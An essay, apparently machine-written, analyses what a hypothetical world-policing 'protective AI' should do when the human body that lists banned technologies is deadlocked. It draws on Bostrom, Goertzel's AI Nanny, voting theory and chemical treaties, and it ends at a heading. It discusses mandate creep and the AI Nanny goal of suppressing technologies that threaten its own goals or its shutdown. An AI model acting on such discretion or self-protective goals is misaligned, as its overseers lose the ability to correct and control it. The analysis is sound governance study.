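# What a Protective AI Should Do About Unlisted Technologies While Its Human Overseers Are Deadlocked

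## What must a protective AI decide when its human overseers are deadlocked?

A protective AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence with the power to stop catastrophic technologies anywhere in the world and a mandate limited to that job. In the simplest design, human institutions keep a list of the technologies they consider catastrophic, and the AI enforces it. Nobody has built such a system and few people have written about this exact design, but it draws on two better-known ideas, Nick Bostrom's argument that the present world order might not survive certain inventions and Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny". If the institutions cannot agree whether to add a suspect new technology to the list, the AI must still either stop it or let it go ahead, with no human decision to follow.

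### The urn and the case for global policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. His main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and banning physics teaching would not have kept the secret for long.

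The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means, at the least, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

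- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly disfavour.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where national security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money or power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

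Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks halting all technological development would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives helps little when a single determined person could cause mass destruction; he roughly guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent. The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. In the most extreme version he describes, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. The scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also acknowledges the dangers, including a world order with a single point of failure.

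The astronomer Milan Ćirković takes the hypothesis seriously, but in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* he favors mapping over policing. He would work out in advance which technologies depend on which others and where the dangerous ones lie. Such a map would help anyone drawing up a list of prohibitions, though they could still disagree about what it showed.

Bostrom's argument can be read as for or against policing a technology that divides opinion. His case for policing covers only activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, which excludes a technology that nearly half the world supports. But he also worries that protection could come too late. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an international agreement for decades, while protection may be needed soon after the danger becomes plain to everyone. It may even be needed before then, if people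 deny the danger or if nobody can explain it publicly without spreading instructions for causing it.

### The AI Nanny and its two conflicting goals

Eight years before Bostrom's article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had proposed giving the guarding to a machine. His AI Nanny would stand about as far above humans in intelligence as humans stand above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. Its purpose was to hold off the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world beyond prediction, while humanity worked out what kind of Singularity it wanted. Goertzel argued that nobody can practicably halt technology, that destruction keeps getting cheaper, and that human monitoring keeps falling behind. He also thought an AI Nanny much easier to build than a superintelligence with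 reliably good aims, and he regarded a permanent brake on technology as undesirable. Its built-in goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods;
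- a mandate to prevent "technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals";
- a strong inhibition against actions whose result "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew of them in advance;
- a mandate to stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals.

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also allowed for a version with no time limit, which would prevent the Singularity forever.

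The prevention mandate can conflict with the majority inhibition. If the AI concludes that a new technique threatens its work but most people want the technique anyway, the mandate calls for blocking it, while the inhibition weighs against doing so. Goertzel does not rank the two goals or say what share of people makes a majority "strong". A decisive vote by a representative body gives the AI good evidence of what people want. In a deadlock, it must estimate from a split vote what humanity as a whole would think if people knew what was coming.

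Read literally, though, the wording already seems to require the AI Nanny to block a technology when its overseers are deadlocked. The inhibition applies to the AI's own actions, and blocking a technology is an action while leaving it alone arguably is not. The inhibition also applies only when a strong majority would oppose the action. If 42 per cent of people would oppose a block, the inhibition doesn't apply, and the AI follows its prevention mandate. Goertzel never discusses this case and may not have intended the result.

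He conceded that specifying the goals precisely is hard and has no perfect solution, and that the AI might misread even the instruction to be open-minded about misreadings. The encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports a stronger objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence. If so, building an AI Nanny as a shortcut would save little work.

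### Why give the AI a list

Limiting the AI Nanny's mandate to a list removes its most worrying task, judging which technologies are threats. Under Goertzel's wording, the AI could suppress an invention because the invention endangered the campaign against scarcity, or because it would let people switch the AI off before its term was up. With a list, it could act on neither ground. The AI has to recognise and stop listed technologies, and if it stops anything else, outsiders can see this by comparing its conduct with the public list. This is the main safeguard against mandate creep, in which the AI's prohibitions grow without anyone having decided on the overall expansion.

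The list also addresses part of Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection, because an AI can enforce its entries without a theory of what is good for humanity. The AI must still interpret the entries as their drafters meant them, which is a smaller problem but not a trivial one.

The drawback is that the AI depends on the listing body, the human institution or institutions that may add technologies to the list or remove them. Goertzel wanted a machine partly because government regulators are too slow to keep up with technology. Returning the decision to human institutions brings back that weakness.

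### What counts as a deadlock

Overseers are deadlocked when a proposal to list a technology has too few votes to pass and too few votes against it to be finally rejected. This can happen only if passing and final rejection have separate thresholds. In many assemblies, a motion that doesn't pass is rejected. Such a body never records a deadlock, but only because its procedure already treats a failed prohibition as permission.

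A proposal is deadlocked when members disagree about it and neither side can outvote the other. A proposal that the body has not yet heard is not deadlocked, because nobody knows how the members would vote, and the remedy is to hear it sooner. A proposal is also not deadlocked while members agree to wait for a study. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear detonation had a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that another ten years of work would settle the question. If they had all agreed to wait, the proposal would have been under study. If some had insisted on waiting and others on testing, and neither camp could outvote the other, it would have been deadlocked. The AI needs instructions for the waiting periods too, but the members have agreed on when those end, while a deadlock may never end.

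Sometimes the members disagree about facts. Physicists who have analysed whether a particle accelerator could turn the planet into strange matter put the chance at practically nil. Bostrom replies that the analysis might contain a hidden flaw, as the calculations for the Castle Bravo nuclear test did. Two careful people can read the same report and reach quite different probabilities, depending on how much they trust the people who wrote it.

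In other cases the overseers agree on the facts but differ in their values. Manhattan Project leaders who all accepted the 1 per cent figure could still have disagreed about whether it was worse than the risk of a German bomb. Similarly, a state might accept the danger of engineered pandemics but refuse the surveillance that would contain them, because it puts its citizens' privacy first.

A deadlock can also arise when a party has something to lose. All research on vetoes shares the premise that an actor who holds one will use it to further its own interests (Ganghof, 2003). Bostrom uses nuclear disarmament as an example of parties agreeing on the danger but not on the remedy. Both superpowers accepted that the threat of annihilation was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions.

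The cause of a deadlock affects what might end it. New experiments can settle a factual dispute but do little to resolve a conflict of values, where the members need to compromise on terms. A member with a stake in the outcome may want compensation, or may hold out for as long as it benefits from the deadlock. But the vote count looks the same whatever the cause. A member with a profitable industry at home has a strong incentive to present its objection as doubt about the evidence, and some of that doubt may be sincere. If a rule told the AI to treat these causes differently, someone would have to identify the cause, and members could dispute that finding too.

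### What holds when nobody decides

Political economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when a vote fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local budget referendums. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest budget possible and proposes a single figure to voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has fixed in advance. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, called this level the reversion point.

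Each voter votes yes if the proposal is at least as good as the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's notation, voter *i* accepts a budget *E* when *Vᵢ(E) ≥ uᵢ(qᵢ)*, where *qᵢ* is that voter's position under the fallback. The official picks the largest *E* that at least half the voters will accept. Suppose the middle voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. With a fallback of 80, the official can get 120, since both are 20 away from 100. With a fallback of 50, the official can get 150, and with a fallback of zero, 200. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get. Romer and Rosenthal reached the odd-looking conclusion that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because requiring consent for every penny makes the fallback zero.

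Oregon's school budget votes later provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, many districts held these votes with a fallback of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The finding matches the theory's prediction and comes from real elections, though school levies in one American state are very different from catastrophic technologies.

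In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Each veto player rules out the changes it likes less than the status quo, and the remaining possible outcomes form the "winset". When there are many veto players with widely differing preferences, the winset is small and policy hardly changes. Tsebelis takes no side on whether that is good, observing that whether people want a system that can change quickly depends on whether they like the status quo.

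In a footnote he adds that "winset of the default outcome" would be more accurate, since the default is usually, but not always, the status quo. The distinction is a technicality for most legislation, but it matters a good deal for a new technology because the status quo is ambiguous. It could mean current law, which doesn't prohibit the technology, or current practice, in which nobody uses it yet. Supporters and opponents can therefore both claim to be defending the status quo, and only an explicit rule can settle which side benefits from inaction.

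Tsebelis also expects bureaucrats and judges to become more active and more independent of legislators when legislators cannot change policy. A protective AI under a deadlocked listing body would be in a similar position, with an enforcement job but no new instructions. The comparison is limited because officials have their own careers and convictions, while an AI's freedom of action depends on its design. Still, it is a reason to write down what the AI should do rather than let it improvise.

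### The same votes under two rules

The rule that fixes what the AI does during a deadlock is the deadlock rule, and it comes in two basic forms. Under presumptive permission, an unlisted technology stays allowed until the listing body lists it. Under presumptive prohibition, a suspected technology stays blocked until the listing body clears it, clearance being a decision that it may go ahead. (Someone must first raise the suspicion, and who may do so is a separate question.)

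Suppose a listing body has 100 members and needs 67 votes either to list a technology or to clear it. All the members vote on a new technology, and 58 want it listed while 42 want it cleared. Listing is nine votes short, and clearance is 25 short.

Under presumptive permission, the technology stays legal and the AI does nothing, although most members want a ban. Under presumptive prohibition, the AI blocks it everywhere, because only 42 members would clear it. The members' views and the evidence are the same in both cases.

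| Members who want the technology listed | Presumptive permission | Presumptive prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 67 or more | Banned | Banned |
| 34 to 66 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 33 or fewer | Allowed | Allowed |

In the middle row, blocking a suspected technology takes 67 members under presumptive permission but only 34 under presumptive prohibition. In Tsebelis's terms, any 34 members acting together are a veto player, though no single member is. The deadlock rule determines whether their refusal keeps the technology legal or blocked. An AI that stands aside until the humans decide is applying presumptive permission, so it isn't neutral.

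The rule also affects what the members offer each other. If the only options are a total ban and total freedom, whichever is the default wins. Real listings could be partial, with licences or exemptions, which would give the members something to bargain over. Suppose restrictions range from 0 (complete freedom) to 100 (a complete ban), and each member has a preferred point and dislikes departures from it equally in both directions. Suppose also that when the members are ordered from the most permissive to the strictest, the 34th prefers 40 and the 67th prefers 70, which fits the split of 58 to 42.

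If complete freedom is the default, a restriction needs 67 votes, and the 34th member casts the deciding vote. This member finds 80 exactly as bad as 0, so those who want a ban can get a regime as strict as 80 if they control the proposal. If a complete ban is the default, the 67th member casts the deciding vote. This member finds 40 exactly as bad as 100, so the technology's supporters can get a regime as loose as 40 if they control the proposal. An extreme default gives its opponents some leverage over the members in the middle, much as a fallback of zero helped the school officials. The side that the default suits has the easier option of proposing nothing and voting no.

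This applies Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning well beyond its original setting. They assumed a single vote by simple majority, voters who know exactly what they are choosing, and an official who always controls the proposal. A listing body would vote repeatedly and argue over the probabilities, and its members would probably fight over who drafts the text. The figures of 80 and 40 are therefore not forecasts. Members would probably still bargain from the default, so changing it would change the terms they would accept even if their opinions stayed the same. A time limit on the default would change those terms again.

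The body also needs to put its deadlock rule in the AI's mandate before the first disputed technology arrives, while members do not yet know which side they will be on. Once the 58 to 42 split is known, every member can work out which rule produces the result they want, and a vote on the rule would presumably divide the same way and fall short by the same nine votes.

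## What happens if the AI enforces only what is listed?

Suppose the AI follows presumptive permission. A laboratory announces a technique, and a member of the listing body who thinks it is catastrophic proposes listing it. Experts report, the members debate, and the vote splits 58 to 42, as before, short of the 67 needed. The laboratory and anyone else who copies the technique may continue using it. Supporters can bring the proposal back at the next meeting with new evidence or a narrower text.

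Until a technique is listed, the AI may only watch and warn. It can track who is working on the technique and how far they have got, and it can tell the listing body or the public what it sees. It may not seize equipment, hold up a shipment, or threaten to do either, since a threat from something that powerful would stop most people as surely as force. Some warnings would have to go to the listing body in private, because a public explanation of the danger might teach people how to cause it. Warnings also give the AI influence over the next vote, so the body's members need their own experts to check the warnings.

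### Notice, authorisation and limited power

One argument for the rule, taken from criminal law, is that people should be able to find out in advance what is forbidden. A research group can read the list before it hires anyone. Advance notice matters more here than with ordinary police, because the AI enforces everywhere and probably immediately. Someone who guesses wrong about an unwritten prohibition can't move to another country and may have no time to appeal. The list doesn't give perfect notice, since its entries have unclear edges and a vote can outlaw a technique a group has already spent years on. A delay between the vote and enforcement reduces the second problem, but with a catastrophic technology the delay is itself a risk.

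A second argument is that every prohibition traces back to a recorded vote in which at least two-thirds of the members supported it. People who object to a prohibition know which decision to reverse and which members to persuade.

The argument from limited power is, I think it fair to say, the one most specific to an AI.

Suppose a fault in the AI's model of risk makes ordinary vaccine research look like weapons work. If the AI enforces only the list, it will issue false warnings that the members can check and ignore, whereas an AI that could act on its own suspicions would close the laboratories. This protection depends on careful drafting of the list. A single vote to add an entry as broad as "dangerous biotechnology" would give the AI wide discretion, and members tired of updating the list might be tempted to replace it with a blanket ban.

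These arguments are about who may forbid things and how, so they apply equally to a harmless technology and to one that would kill everybody. Anyone who relies on them has to accept that the AI will sometimes let people build the deadly kind.

### Does a failed vote show that the danger is unproven?

Supporters of presumptive permission can try to play down that drawback. They can argue that if more than a third of the members have seen the evidence and remain unconvinced, the danger is unproven and the AI has no good reason to act.

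A simple model tells against this. Suppose each of the 100 members judges independently, and each is right 55 per cent of the time, whether the technology is catastrophic or harmless. A split of 58 to 42 is then more likely if the technology is catastrophic, by a factor of

(0.55 / 0.45)^(58 − 42) = (0.55 / 0.45)^16 ≈ 25.

An observer who began by putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent should now put it at about 20 per cent. The proposal failed only because the threshold was 67, and the vote made the danger more credible because more than half the members believed the danger was real. In this model, a vote lowers the estimate only when fewer than half the members support listing.

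Real members read the same few reports, so 100 votes may reflect only a handful of independent judgements, and the factor of 25 shrinks towards 1. They also vote on whether to ban the technology, not whether it is dangerous. A member who puts the risk at 5 per cent may vote no because the expected benefits are large. When the dispute is factual and the opponents have nothing to gain, a failed vote shows only that many informed people still doubt the danger and that more research could change the result.

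Even this evidence about the danger disappears if the 42 opponents voted no to protect industries that make the product, and would have done so whatever the experts reported. The supporters may have interests too, since a state with no such industry gives up little by voting for a ban. Under a consensus rule, a failed vote is weaker evidence still, because one determined member can block a proposal.

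### Twenty years of blocked listings under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, has worked under a consensus rule since 2004. When two countries in different regions report regulatory action against a chemical, an expert Chemical Review Committee checks their notifications against the treaty's criteria. If both notifications meet the criteria, the committee recommends adding the chemical to the treaty's list, Annex III. All 167 parties must then agree before the chemical is added.

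Listing a chemical makes trade in it subject to informed consent, which means that governments exchange safety information and decide whether to accept imports. The treaty "does not ban or restrict trade", according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025).

Chrysotile asbestos, which the World Health Organization recognises as a carcinogen, has been on the agenda for 20 years, longer than any other chemical the committee has proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 May 2025* (2025). The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, but they have never agreed to list it.

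At the 2025 meeting, the parties listed two of the ten recommended chemicals, the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion, and put the other eight on the agenda for the next meeting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) identifies the objectors below, except those for chrysotile asbestos, which come from the Council of the European Union.

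| Chemical not listed in 2025 | Recorded objectors |
|---|---|
| Acetochlor | Several parties, not named |
| Chlorpyrifos | Russia |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Zimbabwe |
| Iprodione | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Russia, Iran (India expressed a reservation) |
| Paraquat | Venezuela, Guatemala, Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay |
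| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Guatemala, Argentina, Paraguay, Ecuador, Guyana, Venezuela |

No row with named objectors has more than six of them. With chlorpyrifos, a single state is on record against the listing.

The failure to list asbestos is very weak evidence that asbestos is safe. The six opponents disputed that the criteria were met and cited a lack of scientific evidence about health effects, but they also cited the mineral's economic importance, which is not one of the criteria. The campaigner Ruff (2017) reported in *Rotterdam Convention* that two asbestos exporters, Russia and Kazakhstan, had led the refusal in 2017. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin found that producer countries were holding up almost all of the remaining chemicals on the agenda.

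Some objections are harder to discount. Brazil complained that the expert committee keeps recommending chemicals for listing based on national decisions that "clearly lack in quality". Other countries fear that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, which would shut their farmers out of markets. Observers at the meeting doubted this, because the main schemes had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. But if the fear is sincere, it would explain why states fight so hard over an information requirement. A protective AI's listing body would presumably meet much stiffer resistance, since its listings would actually be bans.

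For comparison, the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty to eliminate persistent pollutants, agreed in 2025 to end the production and use of the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with a long list of time-limited exemptions. Days later, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention could not agree even to share information about the pesticide when it is traded.

The trade-union confederation ITUC notes that the Stockholm Convention allows listing by a three-quarters vote, which may have given opponents less reason to hold out there. The exemptions must have helped too. Some delegates thought a second listing would only interfere with a treaty that already worked.

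Deadlocks under the Rotterdam Convention do sometimes end. Fenthion had been on the agenda for ten years when the countries blocking it and carbosulfan gave way. Those countries used the two pesticides, whereas the countries that produce the other chemicals mostly have not given way. This suggests that presumptive permission has a weakness that develops over time. While a technology remains legal, people build businesses on it, which gives their governments a reason to vote against restricting it. A new invention has few such defenders at first, but a long deadlock gives it time to gain them.

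### Attempts to change the voting rule

Several groups of states have tried to loosen the consensus requirement. The treaty's general rules of procedure include a fallback vote by two-thirds majority, but the text, as quoted in a decision of the Rotterdam Convention, is in square brackets, meaning the parties have not agreed to it. In 2025 the parties again deferred the question of the brackets to their next meeting. Removing the brackets would not end the consensus requirement for the list in Annex III, because the fallback does not apply where the treaty itself prescribes another procedure, as it does for that annex.

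In 2016, twelve African states therefore proposed amending the treaty so that a three-quarters majority could list a chemical. The International Chrysotile Association, an industry body, lobbied against them, according to ITUC. The EU told the 2017 meeting that it shared the sponsors' frustration with the "growing stalemate" (Council of the European Union, 2017). The Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* shows that the sponsors withdrew the proposal in 2019.

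Switzerland, Australia and Mali then tried to get round the objectors by proposing a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals on which consensus had failed. States that ratified it could add chemicals by vote and would apply the consent procedure among themselves, and other states could ignore it. Adopting the annex meant amending the treaty, which takes consensus or, as a last resort, three-quarters of the parties present and voting. Russia twice appealed against holding the vote, and each appeal required its own secret ballot. When the parties voted on the annex in 2023, 92 of 132 were in favour (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life*, 2023), seven short of the 99 needed.

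In 2025, Kazakhstan went in the other direction and proposed that the parties treat an item as concluded and drop it from the agenda if they had not completed it after three ordinary meetings. Under that rule, delay alone would have turned a blocked listing into a final rejection, and asbestos would have left the agenda long ago. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

Once an institution is running, a minority that benefits from its default can protect the default as well as the individual decisions. This is another reason to settle a protective AI's deadlock rule, and the threshold for changing it, in advance.

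The rest of the Rotterdam record applies less well to the AI. A state that fails to get asbestos listed can still refuse imports or ban asbestos at home, whereas no national ban protects anyone from a technology that can devastate the whole world. Asbestos also harms people gradually, so its opponents have had decades to argue for listing it. And a threshold of 67 per cent is far easier to reach than consensus. The 70 per cent who supported Annex VIII would have met it, and six objectors out of 167 could not have blocked the listing of asbestos. The Rotterdam Convention is therefore better evidence about vetoes than about presumptive permission in general, though it shows how long permission can last when somebody profits from it.

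### A list with a safety net

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, called Schedules, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, but its ban extends to unlisted chemicals. Under the definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The Schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

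A deadlock over listing therefore does less harm. If states can't agree to schedule a new nerve agent, inspectors lose a tool, but using the agent to kill people is still illegal.

The Novichok case tested this arrangement. Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly investigated, and none of the Schedules named them as a group. On 4 March 2018 an attacker in Salisbury, England, used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. A second exposure nearby, on 30 June, killed someone. The British government held Russia responsible, and Russia rejected the accusation. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous agents.

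The treaty has a special procedure for such changes. The organisation's Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council recommends for or against it. If the Council recommends adoption, the change is approved unless a state objects within 90 days. If a state does object, the full Conference of the States Parties decides.

On 14 January 2019 the Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not oppose the decision, according to the former OPCW official Kelle in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Russia had meanwhile submitted its own package of five additions, which the Council voted down in February, largely because the OPCW's technical staff had concluded that one of the five did not meet the criteria. On 9 April, 85 days after the recommendation, Russia objected to the joint proposal,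 and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package.

Both proposals went to the Conference. Russia eventually dropped the part that had failed the technical evaluation, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted the joint proposal together with the rest of the Russian package by consensus. The joint proposal's text, in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), records that one unnamed state had objected within the 90 days. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified the member states.

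Despite bitter accusations between the main parties, the change took effect nearly 20 months after it was proposed. The process went much better than the asbestos talks, probably partly because of the procedure. An objector could delay the change but couldn't end the matter, and Russia could trade its consent for additions it wanted. The stakes for industry were also low, since Novichoks have no commercial market. With a protective AI, the silence rule would help where members are inattentive or would rather not take a public position. It would do little in a body split 58 to 42, where somebody would certainly object.

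### What the safety net misses

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on the Schedules. Its structure combined features of several chemicals that states had just added. Kelle concludes that no list, "no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

The joint proposal was meant to prevent such gaps. Its entries describe whole families of molecules, and by one estimate a partial count comes to about 300 billion theoretical variants. Critics complained that so broad a description might cover chemicals of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might not be enough. Narrower entries make it clearer what is covered but are easier to evade, and a listing body would face the same difficulty with any technology that people can easily vary.

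The purpose criterion covered the Navalny agent, but little enforcement followed. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other states questioned Russia under the treaty's clarification procedure. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address the questions. More states repeated the request the following month. The treaty also provides for inspections on demand, but by the time Kelle wrote, these states appeared to have decided against escalating. Kelle adds that officials who are not chemists can struggle to tell whether a substance is on the Schedules, let alone what its owner intends to do with it.

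A protective AI would have fewer of these difficulties. It could recognise a molecule instantly, and it wouldn't need a state's permission to intervene.

### Could a general clause cover unlisted technologies?

A listing body could follow the chemical treaty by adding a clause to the AI's mandate that prohibits using any technology, listed or not, for mass destruction. If the members deadlocked over a technique with medical uses, the AI would leave hospitals alone but stop anyone preparing to kill millions with it. The AI would still be acting with authority because the members would have voted for the clause in advance, though not on the particular technology. But it would also have to judge what people intend, which requires intrusive surveillance and brings back some of the discretion that the list was supposed to remove.

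The clause fails when a technology is dangerous whatever its user intends. Physicists run particle accelerators to learn, but their good intentions would protect nobody if Bostrom's worry about a hidden flaw in the safety analysis proved right. The chemical treaty's test of types and quantities helps a little, because it doesn't depend entirely on stated intentions. A tonne of nerve agent, for example, is hard to justify as medical research. But if a single experiment or a few grams can cause a catastrophe, even the amount needed for legitimate research is too much.

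The prohibition could instead be defined by outcome, requiring the AI to stop any technology that devastates civilisation. Read strictly, this rule would apply only after the devastation had happened, which is too late. A law against murder is useful even if it applies only after a death, because society survives and can punish the killer to deter others, but a global catastrophe may leave nobody to protect or deter.

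The clause could instead cover technologies that are *likely* to devastate civilisation. The AI would then need to estimate a probability, and someone would have to decide what probability is too high. The members deadlocked on those questions. If the AI acts on its own answers to them, it is no longer applying presumptive permission.

Prohibiting measurable things that come before the harm would be more workable. Nuclear inspectors track plutonium and enriched uranium, which are detectable long before anyone has a bomb. A listing body could likewise prohibit a key ingredient of a suspect technology, or experiments above a certain scale, and the AI could enforce either rule without having to judge anyone's intentions. But someone has to know which ingredients matter, and with a new technology that may be part of the factual dispute. Either rule would also need 67 votes, like any other entry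 on the list.

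## What happens if the AI blocks suspected technologies until they are cleared?

Suppose the AI follows presumptive prohibition instead, and the same laboratory announces the same technique. Someone with the authority declares it suspect, and the AI imposes a provisional block, stopping all use of the technique everywhere before the listing body has voted. The laboratory then submits evidence that the technique is safe, experts review the evidence, and the members vote. Sixty-seven votes for clearance lift the block, and 67 for listing make it permanent.

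If the vote splits 58 to 42 for a ban, as before, the block stays in place. The laboratory can return with better data, but it must persuade 25 members who voted for the ban. Even if 60 members wanted to clear the technique, they would be seven votes short of the 67 needed. A legally provisional block can last for decades, sometimes after the reasons for it no longer apply.

The AI could block the technology only outside the laboratory, so that the developer can still run contained tests. Without an exemption like this, the developer would have to prove the technology safe without testing it. But the exemption is too dangerous for a technology that could cause a catastrophe in a single experiment.

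### Blocking suspects or blocking everything new

Presumptive prohibition blocks much less than a rule that bans every unapproved technology. A better battery or a faster way to read DNA would probably never come under suspicion, so its inventor would not need permission. A general approval rule would make both inventors wait for a vote. If such a rule were enforced worldwide, it would come close to the general halt in technological development that Bostrom rejects.

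The law on dumping waste at sea has moved from a list of banned wastes to a list of allowed ones. The London Convention of 1972 banned ships from dumping certain wastes, including mercury and high-level radioactive waste, and let them dump most others with a permit. The London Protocol of 1996, which replaces the convention for the states that join it, bans all dumping except for a short list of wastes, such as dredged sediment and fish waste, and even these need a permit. Anything else can't be dumped until the parties add it to the list, as they did in 2006 with carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed.

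A list of permitted wastes is workable because there are a limited number of kinds of waste, and a ship that may not dump its cargo can usually take it back to land. Nobody could list all the harmless inventions of the next century. Presumptive prohibition doesn't require such a list, but the easier it is to declare a technology suspect, the closer the rule comes in practice to a general approval rule.

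### Why the developer should produce the evidence

The main argument for the rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows how the technique works, what went wrong in early trials and what it chose not to test. Members of a listing body mostly don't know these things. Under presumptive permission, critics have to prove the danger with whatever they can find out from outside, and the developer loses nothing by keeping quiet. It may even avoid an experiment because the result could help its critics. Under a provisional block, the technique stays out of use if the developer keeps quiet. A developer with good safety results will therefore publish them, and members can reasonably become suspicious of one that publishes nothing. It also seems fair that the developer should pay for the tests, since it expects to profit.

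This argument comes from ordinary regulation, where officials see little of what happens inside a company. It is somewhat weaker when the enforcer is an AI with worldwide surveillance, which might know as much about the laboratory's trials as the laboratory does. The AI could also correct a familiar weakness of the approach, that developers choose what to submit. If a company ran ten studies and submitted only the three that went well, the AI could tell the listing body about the other seven. The rest of the argument concerns experiments that nobody has run yet, which a block gives the developer a reason to design and pay for.

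Some technologies have no developer in this sense. If anyone can copy a cheap method from a published article, no company has much reason to pay to clear it, because rivals would benefit just as much. A harmless method might then stay blocked only because nobody will sponsor the tests. Public money could fund them, but the members would have to agree to spend it.

### Can anyone prove that a technology is harmless?

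Tests can put a limit on a risk but cannot show that it is zero. If a technique has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe each time someone uses it, the chance that *n* uses in a row all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of a technology has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, ruling out that level of risk at the usual 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/*p* harmless trials. A risk of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials to rule out, and a risk of one in a million takes about 3 million. Even that might not be enough, because a technology with a one-in-a-million risk per use would cause a catastrophe about once a year on average if people used it 3,000 times a day. Each trial also carries the risk that it is meant to measure.

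Developers have a better chance of clearing a technology when they know what they are supposed to disprove. If members fear that an engineered virus could spread through the air, researchers can test that in animals kept in containment. But if the fear is that a technique might have effects nobody has thought of, no evidence can rule that out, and the same fear could be raised about any invention. The rule is fairer if whoever raises a suspicion has to explain how the catastrophe would happen. The drawback is that some real dangers may start out as a vague unease that nobody can explain yet.

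Opponents may be able to keep a technique blocked by abstaining, without arguing against it. Suppose that, of 100 members, 60 vote to clear it, 10 vote against and 30 abstain. If clearance takes two-thirds of the votes cast, the technique is cleared with 60 votes out of 70. If it takes two-thirds of all members, or 67 votes, the technique stays blocked. This would suit a government that wants a technology stopped but doesn't want its own industry to know.

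### Modified crops in the European Union

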